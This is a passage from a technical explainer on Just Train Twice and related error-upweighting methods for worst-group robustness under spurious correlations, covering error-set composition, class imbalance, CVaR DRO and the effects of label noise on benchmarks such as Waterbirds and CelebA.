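# When an initial model's misclassifications fail to identify the minority group

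## How error upweighting is meant to find the minority group

Error upweighting is a family of methods for training classifiers to work on both common and rare kinds of examples when nobody has recorded which examples are the rare kind. An engineer trains a first model, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and gives those examples extra weight when training a second model. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) proposed the best-known method, JTT. Whether error upweighting works depends almost entirely on which examples the first model gets wrong.

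### Spurious attributes, groups and the worst group

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto scenery from a different dataset. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, so a gull pasted onto a bamboo forest is still labeled a waterbird.

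A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, here the background, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups. The usual link between background and label fails in the minority groups, which are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

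Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded label $y_i$ of the input $x_i$. Minimising this average is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Those 56 images make up about 1.2% of the average, so a model can do badly on all of them while raising the average only slightly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way until it fitted the training set perfectly, it classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

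That second figure is the worst-group accuracy. For a classifier $h$ and groups $g$,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \Pr\left[h(X)=Y \mid g\right]$$

Low worst-group accuracy alongside high average accuracy usually means that the model relies on the spurious attribute as a shortcut.

Three other datasets come up alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labeled blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Women who are not blond are far more numerous but also count as a minority group, because "minority" here means that the spurious correlation doesn't hold for the group, not that the group is small. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" or "nobody"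 in the second sentence, which correlates with contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the pairs. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, and its spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities. That gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

If every training example has a group label, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) can address the problem directly by minimising the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. But these labels are expensive to collect. For CivilComments, an annotator would have to mark every identity that every comment mentions. JTT is designed for training sets without group labels.

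### Just Train Twice, step by step

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train an identification model on the whole training set in the ordinary way, but stop after $T$ steps.
2. Run this model over the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples are the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each member of $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
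4. Train the final model on the new set, again in the ordinary way.

The final model therefore minimises

$$J_E(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times example $i$ appears in the new set: $\lambda$ if it belongs to $E$, and 1 if it doesn't.

Setting the upweight factor $\lambda$ to 1 is equivalent to ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for the two text datasets. If the Waterbirds error set consisted of exactly the 56 waterbirds on land, a factor of 100 would make them count as 5,600 images beside 4,739 others, raising their share of the training set from 1.2% to 54%. But any other image in the error set gets the same factor, regardless of why the first model misclassified it.

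None of the four steps uses a group label, but Liu and colleagues needed group labels on a small validation set to choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings.

A year earlier, *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had introduced a version with continuous weights instead of a cut-off between errors and non-errors. It trains two networks side by side and biases the first on purpose. The first network's loss function multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Examples the network already fits well therefore count for more, which reinforces what it learned early. The second network trains on all the data, with each example weighted by $W=\ell_B/(\ell_B+\ell_D)$, where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the second network's. An example gets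 a weight near 1 if only the biased network has a high loss on it, and near 0 if only the second network does. The weights change as training goes on. In an experiment on handwritten digits that had a matching colour in 99.5% of the training images, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4% on a test set where colour gave no clue to the digit.

### Why the errors should be minority examples

Both methods rely on the assumption that, early in training, the model fits the spurious attribute before anything else. If so, the examples it still gets wrong are the minority examples, where the attribute points to the wrong label.

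There was decent evidence for this before JTT. Nam and colleagues trained a network to read coloured digits when colour almost always matched the digit. On a test set without this correlation, it scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When they swapped the roles, so that colour was the label and the digit's shape was the spurious attribute, the network scored 99.97%, against 100.0% for its counterpart. They interpret this to mean that a spurious attribute harms a model only if it is easier to learn than the label. In the harmful case, the majority examples' loss fell quickly to almost nothing, while the minority examples' loss first rose and came down only after the majority's had nearly vanished. JTT collects its errors after the majority's loss has fallen and before the minority's does.

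Sagawa and colleagues found that after a single pass over Waterbirds, their network classified 86.2% of the training images correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. On CelebA, the worst-group figure was 14.2%. The errors at that point would have included most of the worst group in each dataset. When trained to the end, the same network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, which would have left no error set at all. On MultiNLI, the language model already had 78.6% of its worst training group right after three passes, so its errors would have included only about a fifth of that group. Liu and colleagues used other training settings for JTT, so these figures don't carry over directly to it. Still, they suggest that the assumption that errors capture the minority group holds far better on the two image datasets than on MultiNLI.

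Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, have since written a version of the assumption out as an explicit condition, which makes it easier to see what it demands. Take the model's internal representation of an example and multiply it by the label, coded as +1 or −1. Suppose the result has the form $u+Qv+\xi$. The vector $u$ is the genuine evidence for the label, $v$ is the contribution of the spurious attribute, and $\xi$ is noise particular to the example. $Q$ is +1 if the attribute agrees with the label and −1 if it conflicts. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular, and let the classifier score examples along the direction $w=\alpha u+\beta v$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both positive. The margin, meaning the strength of the model's support for the recorded label, then works out as

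$$s=\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2+Q\,\beta\lVert v\rVert^2+\langle \xi,w\rangle$$

Wang and colleagues prove that if the noise averages out within each kind of example, the average margins of agreeing and conflicting examples differ by $2\beta\lVert v\rVert^2$. If the noise term is also always smaller than $\beta\lVert v\rVert^2$, every conflicting example has a lower margin than every agreeing one.

Their own method needs only this ordering, because it splits the training set at the median margin. In JTT, an example enters the error set only if its margin is negative. For a conflicting example, this means the shortcut must outweigh the real evidence, or (noise aside) $\beta\lVert v\rVert^2>\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2$. A model that relies slightly on the background but has also learned a fair amount about birds will classify many waterbirds on land correctly, and JTT will leave them at a weight of one.

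### What JTT achieved in 2021, and where it stands now

Liu and colleagues reported these worst-group test accuracies in 2021:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO (knows the groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

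(Ordinary training does better on Waterbirds here than the 60.0% above, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings and stopping point for worst-group accuracy on the validation set.)

Liu and colleagues report that JTT closed, on average, 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It closed about 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure deserves the least weight because group DRO can't handle overlapping groups and had to use four coarse ones there. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on that dataset as group DRO. JTT also lowered average accuracy, most of all on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

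Still, the result was striking for such a simple procedure, and JTT became a standard baseline. It is no longer near the top. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list it at 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA. Their own method reaches 90.9% and 90.4%, about level with group DRO, and it weights training examples by their similarity to a small validation sample with known groups instead of using errors. They consider the premise that high-loss examples are informative to be fragile even on clean data, because which examples have a high loss depends on the particular model and how its training went. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that they improved subgroup accuracy under only some types of shift, which is another reason for caution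 about the whole field.

### Precision, recall and enrichment

Final accuracy is only indirect evidence about the error set. To examine the set itself, Liu and colleagues took the training data's group labels, which JTT never sees, and computed three quantities. For a group $g$ and a training set of $n$ examples:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap g|}{|E|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap g|}{|g|},\qquad \text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{precision}}{|g|/n}$$

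Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. Recall is the share of the group that falls in the error set. Enrichment is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data, so a value of 1 means the group is no more common among the errors than it would be in a random sample.

If a training set has 1,000 images, 20 of them from the minority group, and the identification model makes 100 errors, 15 of them on minority images, then recall is 75% and precision is 15%. Enrichment is 7.5, because the minority's share of the errors is 7.5 times its 2% share of the training set, but 85 of the 100 upweighted images are from outside the group. As $\lambda$ grows, the errors make up more of the second training set, so the minority's share of that set approaches the precision, reaching 13.8% at $\lambda=100$. The second round can therefore train mostly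 on the wrong images even when enrichment is high, particularly if the group was tiny to begin with. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues measured an enrichment of about 16 for waterbirds on land.

Precision and recall can fall for several reasons. A majority example with a wrong label enters the error set exactly when the model predicts its true class, and the wrong label flips the sign of its margin in the formula above, which puts it lower than a genuine minority example. Other majority examples have the right label but are hard to classify because they are ambiguous, atypical or from a rare class. The identification model may also fit the minority examples before its errors are collected, either because the spurious attribute was never much easier to learn than the label or because training ran too long, a risk that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022)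 raises specifically for JTT. If the data contain several spurious attributes, the errors occur where the model's main shortcut fails, so upweighting them can make the final model rely more on another shortcut.

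## What error sets contain besides minority examples

Even a model that relies heavily on a shortcut gets some majority examples wrong, and majority examples are so numerous that these mistakes can easily outnumber the minority examples in the error set. Let $\pi$ be the minority groups' share of the training data, $e_{\min}$ the identification model's error rate on minority examples, and $e_{\text{maj}}$ its error rate on majority examples. Then

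$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,e_{\min}}{\pi\,e_{\min}+(1-\pi)\,e_{\text{maj}}}$$

Precision is the fraction of misclassified training examples that belong to the minority group. Recall is $e_{\min}$, the fraction of minority training examples that are misclassified.

Take a training set with 5% minority examples and a model that gets 80% of them wrong:

| Error rate on majority examples | Error set as a share of the training data | Precision | Enrichment |
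|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 81% | 16.2 |
| 2% | 5.9% | 68% | 13.6 |
| 5% | 8.8% | 46% | 9.1 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 30% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 23.0% | 17% | 3.5 |

Recall is 80% in every row. Precision drops below 50% once the majority error rate passes 4.2%, so even if a model classifies 95% of majority examples correctly, its error set consists mostly of majority examples.

A group's enrichment, which is precision divided by $\pi$, equals the error rate on that group divided by the model's overall error rate. We can therefore calculate the fraction of any group that the model misclassified from the group's enrichment and the size of the error set.

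### The makeup of JTT's error sets

Liu and colleagues measured the precision and recall of JTT's error sets for the group on which ordinary training does worst. The last column below is calculated from their rounded figures (recall × the group's share of the data ÷ precision); they don't report it.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall | Size of error set (calculated) |
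|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | about 5.5% of the data |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | "neither" pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | about 11% |

Recall is high except on MultiNLI, but between 81% and 98% of each error set comes from outside the worst group.

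On Waterbirds, this is partly because the worst group is only one of two minority groups. Liu and colleagues also give the enrichment of every group, and LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the group sizes. Together they give a fairly complete picture of the roughly 260 images in the error set (the last two columns are again calculations):

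| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Share of error set | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.1% |

Minority examples make up about 46% of the error set. Nearly all the rest are waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. Landbirds on land are almost absent, even though they make up nearly three quarters of the training data.

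MultiNLI is very different. The identification model stops training after two passes over the data and still gets nearly a third of it wrong. By the same calculation, about 96% of its errors are sentence pairs with no negation word (38% are contradictions, 35% are "neither" pairs and 24% are entailments). The negation shortcut can't explain many of these errors. Only 7% of the training pairs contain negation words, and the three labels are almost equally common among the rest (30%, 35% and 35%), so knowing that a pair has no negation word barely helps predict its label. Most of these pairs are probably just hard, or the model gets them wrong because of some other shortcut that nobody has labeled. Even a fully trained model gets about 18% of MultiNLI's test pairs wrong, compared with 3% on Waterbirds.

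With three labels, Liu and colleagues find no clean way to divide the groups into those where the correlation holds and those where it doesn't, so it isn't clear which of these pairs to call minority examples. Contradictions without a negation word arguably break the correlation, and that group does have a slightly raised enrichment of 1.35.

On MultiNLI, upweighting the error set by JTT's factor of 6 raises the worst group's share of the second training set from 1.0% to only about 1.7%, because JTT upweights the other errors equally. On Waterbirds, the share rises from 1.2% to about 16%. The MultiNLI reweighting still weakens the shortcut somewhat, since the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word falls from 76% to about 53%.

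Any real gain from that is doubtful. Liu and colleagues reported a gain of nearly five points in worst-group accuracy, but Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got 67.5% with JTT and 67.6% with ordinary training. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, used the published JTT code and got 68.1%. Their own method is meant to produce a better error set by giving each training example an extra trainable term during the first round. That term can fit the label of a hard example so that the network doesn't have to learn it. The method reached 71.2%, well below the 76.6% they list for group DRO.

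### Why rare classes fill the error set

The waterbirds on water are in the error set largely because only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and a model that hasn't finished learning tends to predict the more common label.

The margin formula from Wang and colleagues can accommodate this with one more term. Suppose the classifier also has a constant offset of size $b$ in favour of the common class. Then

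$$s=\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2+Q\,\beta\lVert v\rVert^2+\langle\xi,w\rangle\pm b$$

with a plus sign for examples of the common class and a minus sign for examples of the rare class. A rare-class example that conflicts with the shortcut has two terms against it, so it should have the lowest margin. A common-class example that agrees with the shortcut has none against it and should have the highest. The other two groups fall in between, and their order depends on whether the shortcut or the offset is stronger. On Waterbirds the shortcut seems to be stronger, since the model misclassified 37% of landbirds on water and 13% of waterbirds on water.

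On CelebA the order is reversed. Blond women have an enrichment of 5.42, meaning the identification model misclassified nearly half of them, and they make up about three quarters of the error set. Women who are not blond, the other minority group, are much rarer among the errors than in the training data. A likely reason is that only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, even though blond hair is more common among women than men. A model that looked only at gender would therefore do best by predicting "not blond" for everyone, and it would misclassify all the blond people and no one else.

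CivilComments is the most extreme case. Toxic comments have an enrichment of about 8.5 whichever of the eight identities they mention, and non-toxic comments have an enrichment below 0.1. The error set and the toxic class each make up about 11% of the training data, so the identification model labeled almost everything non-toxic, and its errors are more or less the toxic comments. If the shortcut were causing the errors, harmless comments that mention an identity should be common in the error set, but they are almost absent. JTT's factor of 6 raises toxic comments from 11% of the training set to roughly 43%, which is close to balancing the two labels directly. That probably explains why label balancing did so well on this dataset.

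If class imbalance explains much of what JTT achieves, plain class balancing should do about as well. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by sampling training examples so that each class appears equally often, without using an identification model. They searched more widely for good settings than Liu and colleagues had, which helped ordinary training a great deal on CelebA. Their worst-group accuracies were:

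| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class balancing | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |

JTT had no clear advantage in the table over class balancing, which makes no attempt to find minority examples. The table doesn't show that class balancing is better either, because most of the differences are within the variation between runs (JTT's standard deviation on CelebA was 7.7 points).

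LaBonte and colleagues isolated the effect of class balance more cleanly by retraining only the last layer of a trained network on held-out data, once with the classes in their natural proportions and once with them balanced. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7% on CelebA and from 57.6% to 80.4% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, where the three classes are already the same size, the accuracy went from 64.6% to 64.7%. MultiNLI is therefore the only one of the four datasets where JTT has to find minority examples to help, and two later groups found no real benefit from JTT there.

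### Majority examples that help

Waterbirds on water are not minority examples, but when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They attribute the drop to label imbalance, since the error set had been adding weight to waterbirds, a rare class.

The group counts suggest another reason. With $\lambda=100$, the second training set contains roughly 4,900 waterbirds on land, 7,000 landbirds on water, 14,500 waterbirds on water and 3,900 landbirds on land. Waterbirds make up 67% of the water images, down from 85%, and 56% of the land images, up from less than 2%, so the background no longer predicts the label well. Removing the apparent contamination by returning the waterbirds on water to a weight of one would leave only 1,057 of them beside the 7,000 landbirds on water, which would create a strong new spurious correlation between water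 backgrounds and landbirds.

In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly the minority examples, which is equivalent to using an error set with perfect precision and recall. This scored 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. On CelebA, the minority examples are 1,387 blond men and 71,629 women who are not blond, so giving them all the same extra weight makes blond hair even rarer in the training data. Precision and recall can therefore be misleading measures of an error set's quality. The final model needs a sensible balance among all the groups, which group labels can provide if each group gets its own weight.

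Liu and colleagues also replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. On this dataset, JTT seems to work mainly because its error set gives each group roughly the right amount of extra weight, and the particular images hardly matter.

Replacing images in the error set preserves worst-group accuracy only if the replacements come from the same groups as the originals. In another test, researchers replaced the error-set images whose background matches the bird with random images whose background also matches the bird, and worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Most such images show landbirds on land, so a random draw would contain far fewer waterbirds than the original errors did.

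A recent preprint also suggests that low precision can be tolerable. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains a network on Waterbirds to completion, blurs each training image, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. The idea is that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule that survives blurring, but has memorised minority images by their fine detail. The test flagged about 70% of each minority group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water, the two majority groups. Even so, 293 of the 462 flagged images were majority examples, a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

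Kumar concludes that precision matters less than recall because upweighting a majority example does little harm. That fits the JTT results on Waterbirds, but the experiment covers one dataset and one training run. It also caps the total weight of the flagged images, so false positives can't dominate the second round of training as they could with a fixed upweight factor.

### Recomputing the set during training

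JTT computes its error set once and then keeps it fixed. An older approach, CVaR DRO, updates the set continually. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest losses:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_{i} q_i=1$$

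The weights $q_i$ maximize the loss, but no example can have a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$. The worst case therefore gives equal weight to the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses and zero weight to the rest. The set of highest-loss examples changes as the model changes.

CVaR DRO sounds similar to JTT, but it did much worse in tests by Liu and colleagues. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, about 11 and 17 points below JTT's. To find out why, they tracked the high-loss set during training.

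On Waterbirds, where the best $\alpha$ was 0.2, the set kept shifting between the worst group and other groups. At some points it contained as little as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed set always contained nearly 90%. They report that precision moved between 1% and 10%, against 19% for JTT. (The top of that range is hard to square with the size of the set, since 56 images can make up at most 6% of a fifth of the training data.)

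On CelebA the set was much smaller, with $\alpha=0.00852$, equal to the share of blond men in the training data. Its precision was slightly better than JTT's, but it contained only 13% of the blond men, compared with nearly 95% for JTT. On MultiNLI, where $\alpha$ was 0.5, the worst group's share of the set fell steadily during training.

Liu and colleagues then made JTT more like CVaR DRO. They trained the identification model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs (full passes over the training data) and started the second round as usual. Every $K$ epochs, they replaced the error set with the final model's current errors. They retuned the other settings for each value of $K$.

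| Error set refreshed every | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

They conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears critical. Their results support a weaker claim, that refreshing it often does harm, because refreshing every 30 or 50 epochs did at least as well as never refreshing. A plausible reason is that once the model has fitted the upweighted minority images, they drop out of the error set and go back to a weight of one before the model has learned anything lasting from them. Other examples would then take their place, producing the back-and-forth that CVaR DRO showed on the same dataset.

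### Where difficulty is a good guide to the minority

All of these methods assume that minority examples are among the harder ones. The broadest recent check of this assumption comes from research on coresets, which are small subsets of a training set meant to train a model nearly as well as the full set would. Many coreset methods score each example's difficulty and keep the hardest. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how well five such scores identify minority examples across ten datasets.

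Three of the scores depend on how a model learns the task. EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the recorded label, uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the forgetting score counts how often the model learns an example and later gets it wrong. The other two use distances between embeddings, which are a pretrained network's internal representations of its inputs. One is an example's distance from the nearest cluster centre, and the other is its distance from the centre of its own class.

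EL2N is the score closest to what JTT does. With two classes, it equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. The model misclassifies an example when $p$ is below one half, so its error set contains exactly the examples with an EL2N score above $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.71.

Dharmasiri and colleagues evaluated each score by its average precision, the mean of the precision at successive cut-offs down the ranking. For a random ranking, this is about equal to the minority's share of the data. In their main comparison, EL2N and uncertainty were well above random on all five datasets: coloured digits, Waterbirds, CivilComments, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) and UrbanCars (city and country cars, here shown beside an object typical of one setting).

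The forgetting score was less dependable. It reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, where a random ranking scores 4.7%, and 13.8% on UrbanCars against 5.0%, but only 35.9% on MetaShift against 30.4%. The embedding scores worked on the coloured digits and to some extent on Waterbirds, but were close to random on the other three datasets. Distance from the class centre, for example, scored 5.2% on UrbanCars and 37.3% on CivilComments, where random rankings score 5.0% and 38.2%. A score that works well on Waterbirds may therefore be nearly useless on more realistic data.

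Even when a score does find minority examples, training on the hardest examples doesn't always help. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on 40% of each dataset, balancing the classes as far as possible, and found these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Random examples | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
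| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| UrbanCars (objects) | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Class balancing may explain the odd CelebA row. A balanced 40% subset has room for about 32,600 photographs of blond people, but the training set has only 24,267, so every such subset should include all of them. The difficulty score then affects only which non-blond photographs are chosen. The hardest of these would show the people who look most nearly blond, and training on them could make the model less likely to label anyone blond, including blond men. The same arithmetic applies to toxic comments in CivilComments.

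The failures are worse with smaller subsets. Models trained on the hardest 10% of CivilComments classified only 10.0% of test comments correctly on average, while random guessing would give 50%. On MultiNLI they averaged 19.5%, while guessing among three labels would give about 33%. A model that scores this far below chance must have learned something close to the reverse of the task. This could happen if most of the hardest examples look like they belong to another class, because they are ambiguous or mislabeled.

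These results also limit what one can conclude from the swap experiment on Waterbirds, in which the choice of images within a group barely mattered. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars with the same number of examples from each group, and varied only which examples they took. Choosing the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. JTT's second round is probably less sensitive to which examples are chosen, because it still includes the rest of the training data.

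LaBonte and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they fine-tuned the last layer of a trained network on a small set of held-out examples. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% when they chose the examples with the highest loss and 80.5% when they chose examples at random. On MultiNLI, the high-loss examples did better, with 72.2% against 65.0%. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that selecting by misclassification picks out the most difficult or noisiest examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest 3% of examples improved worst-group accuracy in several of the cases where their hardest subsets had failed worst, including the 5% subsets of Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShift.

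## How mislabelled examples take over the error set

Mislabelled examples are an extreme case of the hard examples that fill error sets, because any reasonably good identification model will misclassify most of them. If the minority group is small, a modest rate of label noise is enough for mislabelled examples to outnumber it in the error set. Upweighting the error set by a large factor can then make the final model misclassify the majority.

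Two short derivations show how this happens. They are new, not taken from the papers below, and they rely on a very crude identification model, so they need checking against experiments.

### Which flipped labels enter the error set

Take two classes, and let the minority groups make up a share $\pi$ of the training data. Each recorded label is wrong with probability $\eta$, whatever the group. The identification model predicts from the spurious attribute alone, so on Waterbirds it would call every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. There are then four kinds of training example:

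| Example | Model predicts | Recorded label | In the error set? | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, right label | true class | true class | no | $(1-\pi)(1-\eta)$ |
| Majority, flipped label | true class | other class | yes | $(1-\pi)\eta$ |
| Minority, right label | other class | true class | yes | $\pi(1-\eta)$ |
| Minority, flipped label | other class | other class | no | $\pi\eta$ |

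Flipping a label puts a majority example into the error set and takes a minority example out. The second round needs minority examples with the right label, and their share of the error set is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)}{\pi(1-\eta)+(1-\pi)\eta}$$

This is the general precision formula with an error rate of $1-\eta$ on the minority and $\eta$ on the majority. For a minority share of 5%, it gives:

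| Label noise rate | Error set as a share of the training data | Precision for correctly labelled minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 32% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 17% |
| 30% | 32.0% | 11% |

Precision is 50% when the noise rate $\eta$ equals the minority's share of the data, $\pi$, which is about 5% on Waterbirds. At higher noise rates, the error set contains more mislabelled majority examples than useful minority examples.

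Recall and enrichment do little to reveal that mislabelled examples have taken over the error set. At 10% noise, the error set still contains 90% of the minority examples, and correctly labelled minority examples are about seven times as common there as in the training data. But mislabelled majority examples are enriched by the same factor, because the model misclassifies every example of both kinds, and JTT gives both the same weight.

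A better identification model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it learns enough about birds to recognise the true class of half the minority examples, and gets the majority right as before. At 10% noise, precision falls from 32% to 19%, because half of the correctly labelled minority examples leave the error set while all the mislabelled majority examples stay.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, prove a result for the far end of this range. They consider two classes and $d$ independent yes-or-no features, each of which carries at least some information about the class. They fit the best linear model to the noisy labels and take the fraction $\theta$ of examples with the highest error. The probability that one of these examples has a wrong label is at least

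$$\min\left(1,\frac{\eta}{\theta}\right)-\frac{C}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $d$. With many features, the model gets the true class of almost every example right, so wrong labels are nearly the only errors left. At 10% noise, at least 71% of the worst 14% of examples would be mislabelled (for large $d$), and so would practically all of the worst 10%.

### What the second round learns from them

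In JTT's second round, the right labels in the majority groups keep a weight of 1 and the wrong labels get $\lambda$. The wrong labels outweigh the right ones if $\lambda\eta>1-\eta$, or

$$\lambda>\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

The threshold is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. It doesn't depend on the size of the minority.

In the minority groups, the correct labels get the extra weight, so they outweigh the wrong ones whenever $\eta$ is below one half. Past the threshold, most of the weight in every group is therefore on the class opposite to the one the attribute suggests. For birds on water, most of the weight is on the landbird label, because the wrong labels are upweighted for waterbirds and the correct labels are upweighted for landbirds. A model that fits this data will call every bird on water a landbird and every bird on land a waterbird, so it will be right on the minority groups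 and wrong on the majority groups.

Upweighting can reverse the link between background and label even when all the labels are right. If the error set contained exactly the 5% of minority images and $\lambda$ were 100, about 84% of the weight would be on images whose background conflicts with their label. A model could still fit the data perfectly by learning about birds, because every label would match the bird. Once noise passes the threshold, learning about birds no longer helps, because even a model given both the bird and the background would fit the data best by misclassifying the majority.

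Solving the inequality for $\eta$ gives the noise rate a given upweight factor can tolerate, $1/(1+\lambda)$. For the factors that Liu and colleagues chose, the limits are:

| Dataset | $\lambda$ in JTT | Noise rate at which wrong labels outweigh right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 1.0% |
| CelebA | 50 | 2.0% |
| CivilComments | 6 | 14% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 25% |

(MultiNLI has three classes. The calculation assumes that the wrong labels split evenly between the two other classes, and it asks when one of those outweighs the right class.)

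If the crude model were accurate, mislabelling 1% of the examples would be enough to ruin JTT on Waterbirds, while the settings for the text datasets would be fairly safe.

### JTT with artificially flipped labels

Oh and colleagues ran the most informative test of this. They flipped each example's binary label with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. They used a pretrained ResNet-50, as Liu and colleagues did, took most of their settings from earlier papers, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. For JTT, they trained the identification model for 50 epochs on Waterbirds and one epoch on CelebA, then added the error set to the training data 50 times. They list only one set of JTT settings per dataset, so they probably didn't retune $\lambda$ as the noise increased.

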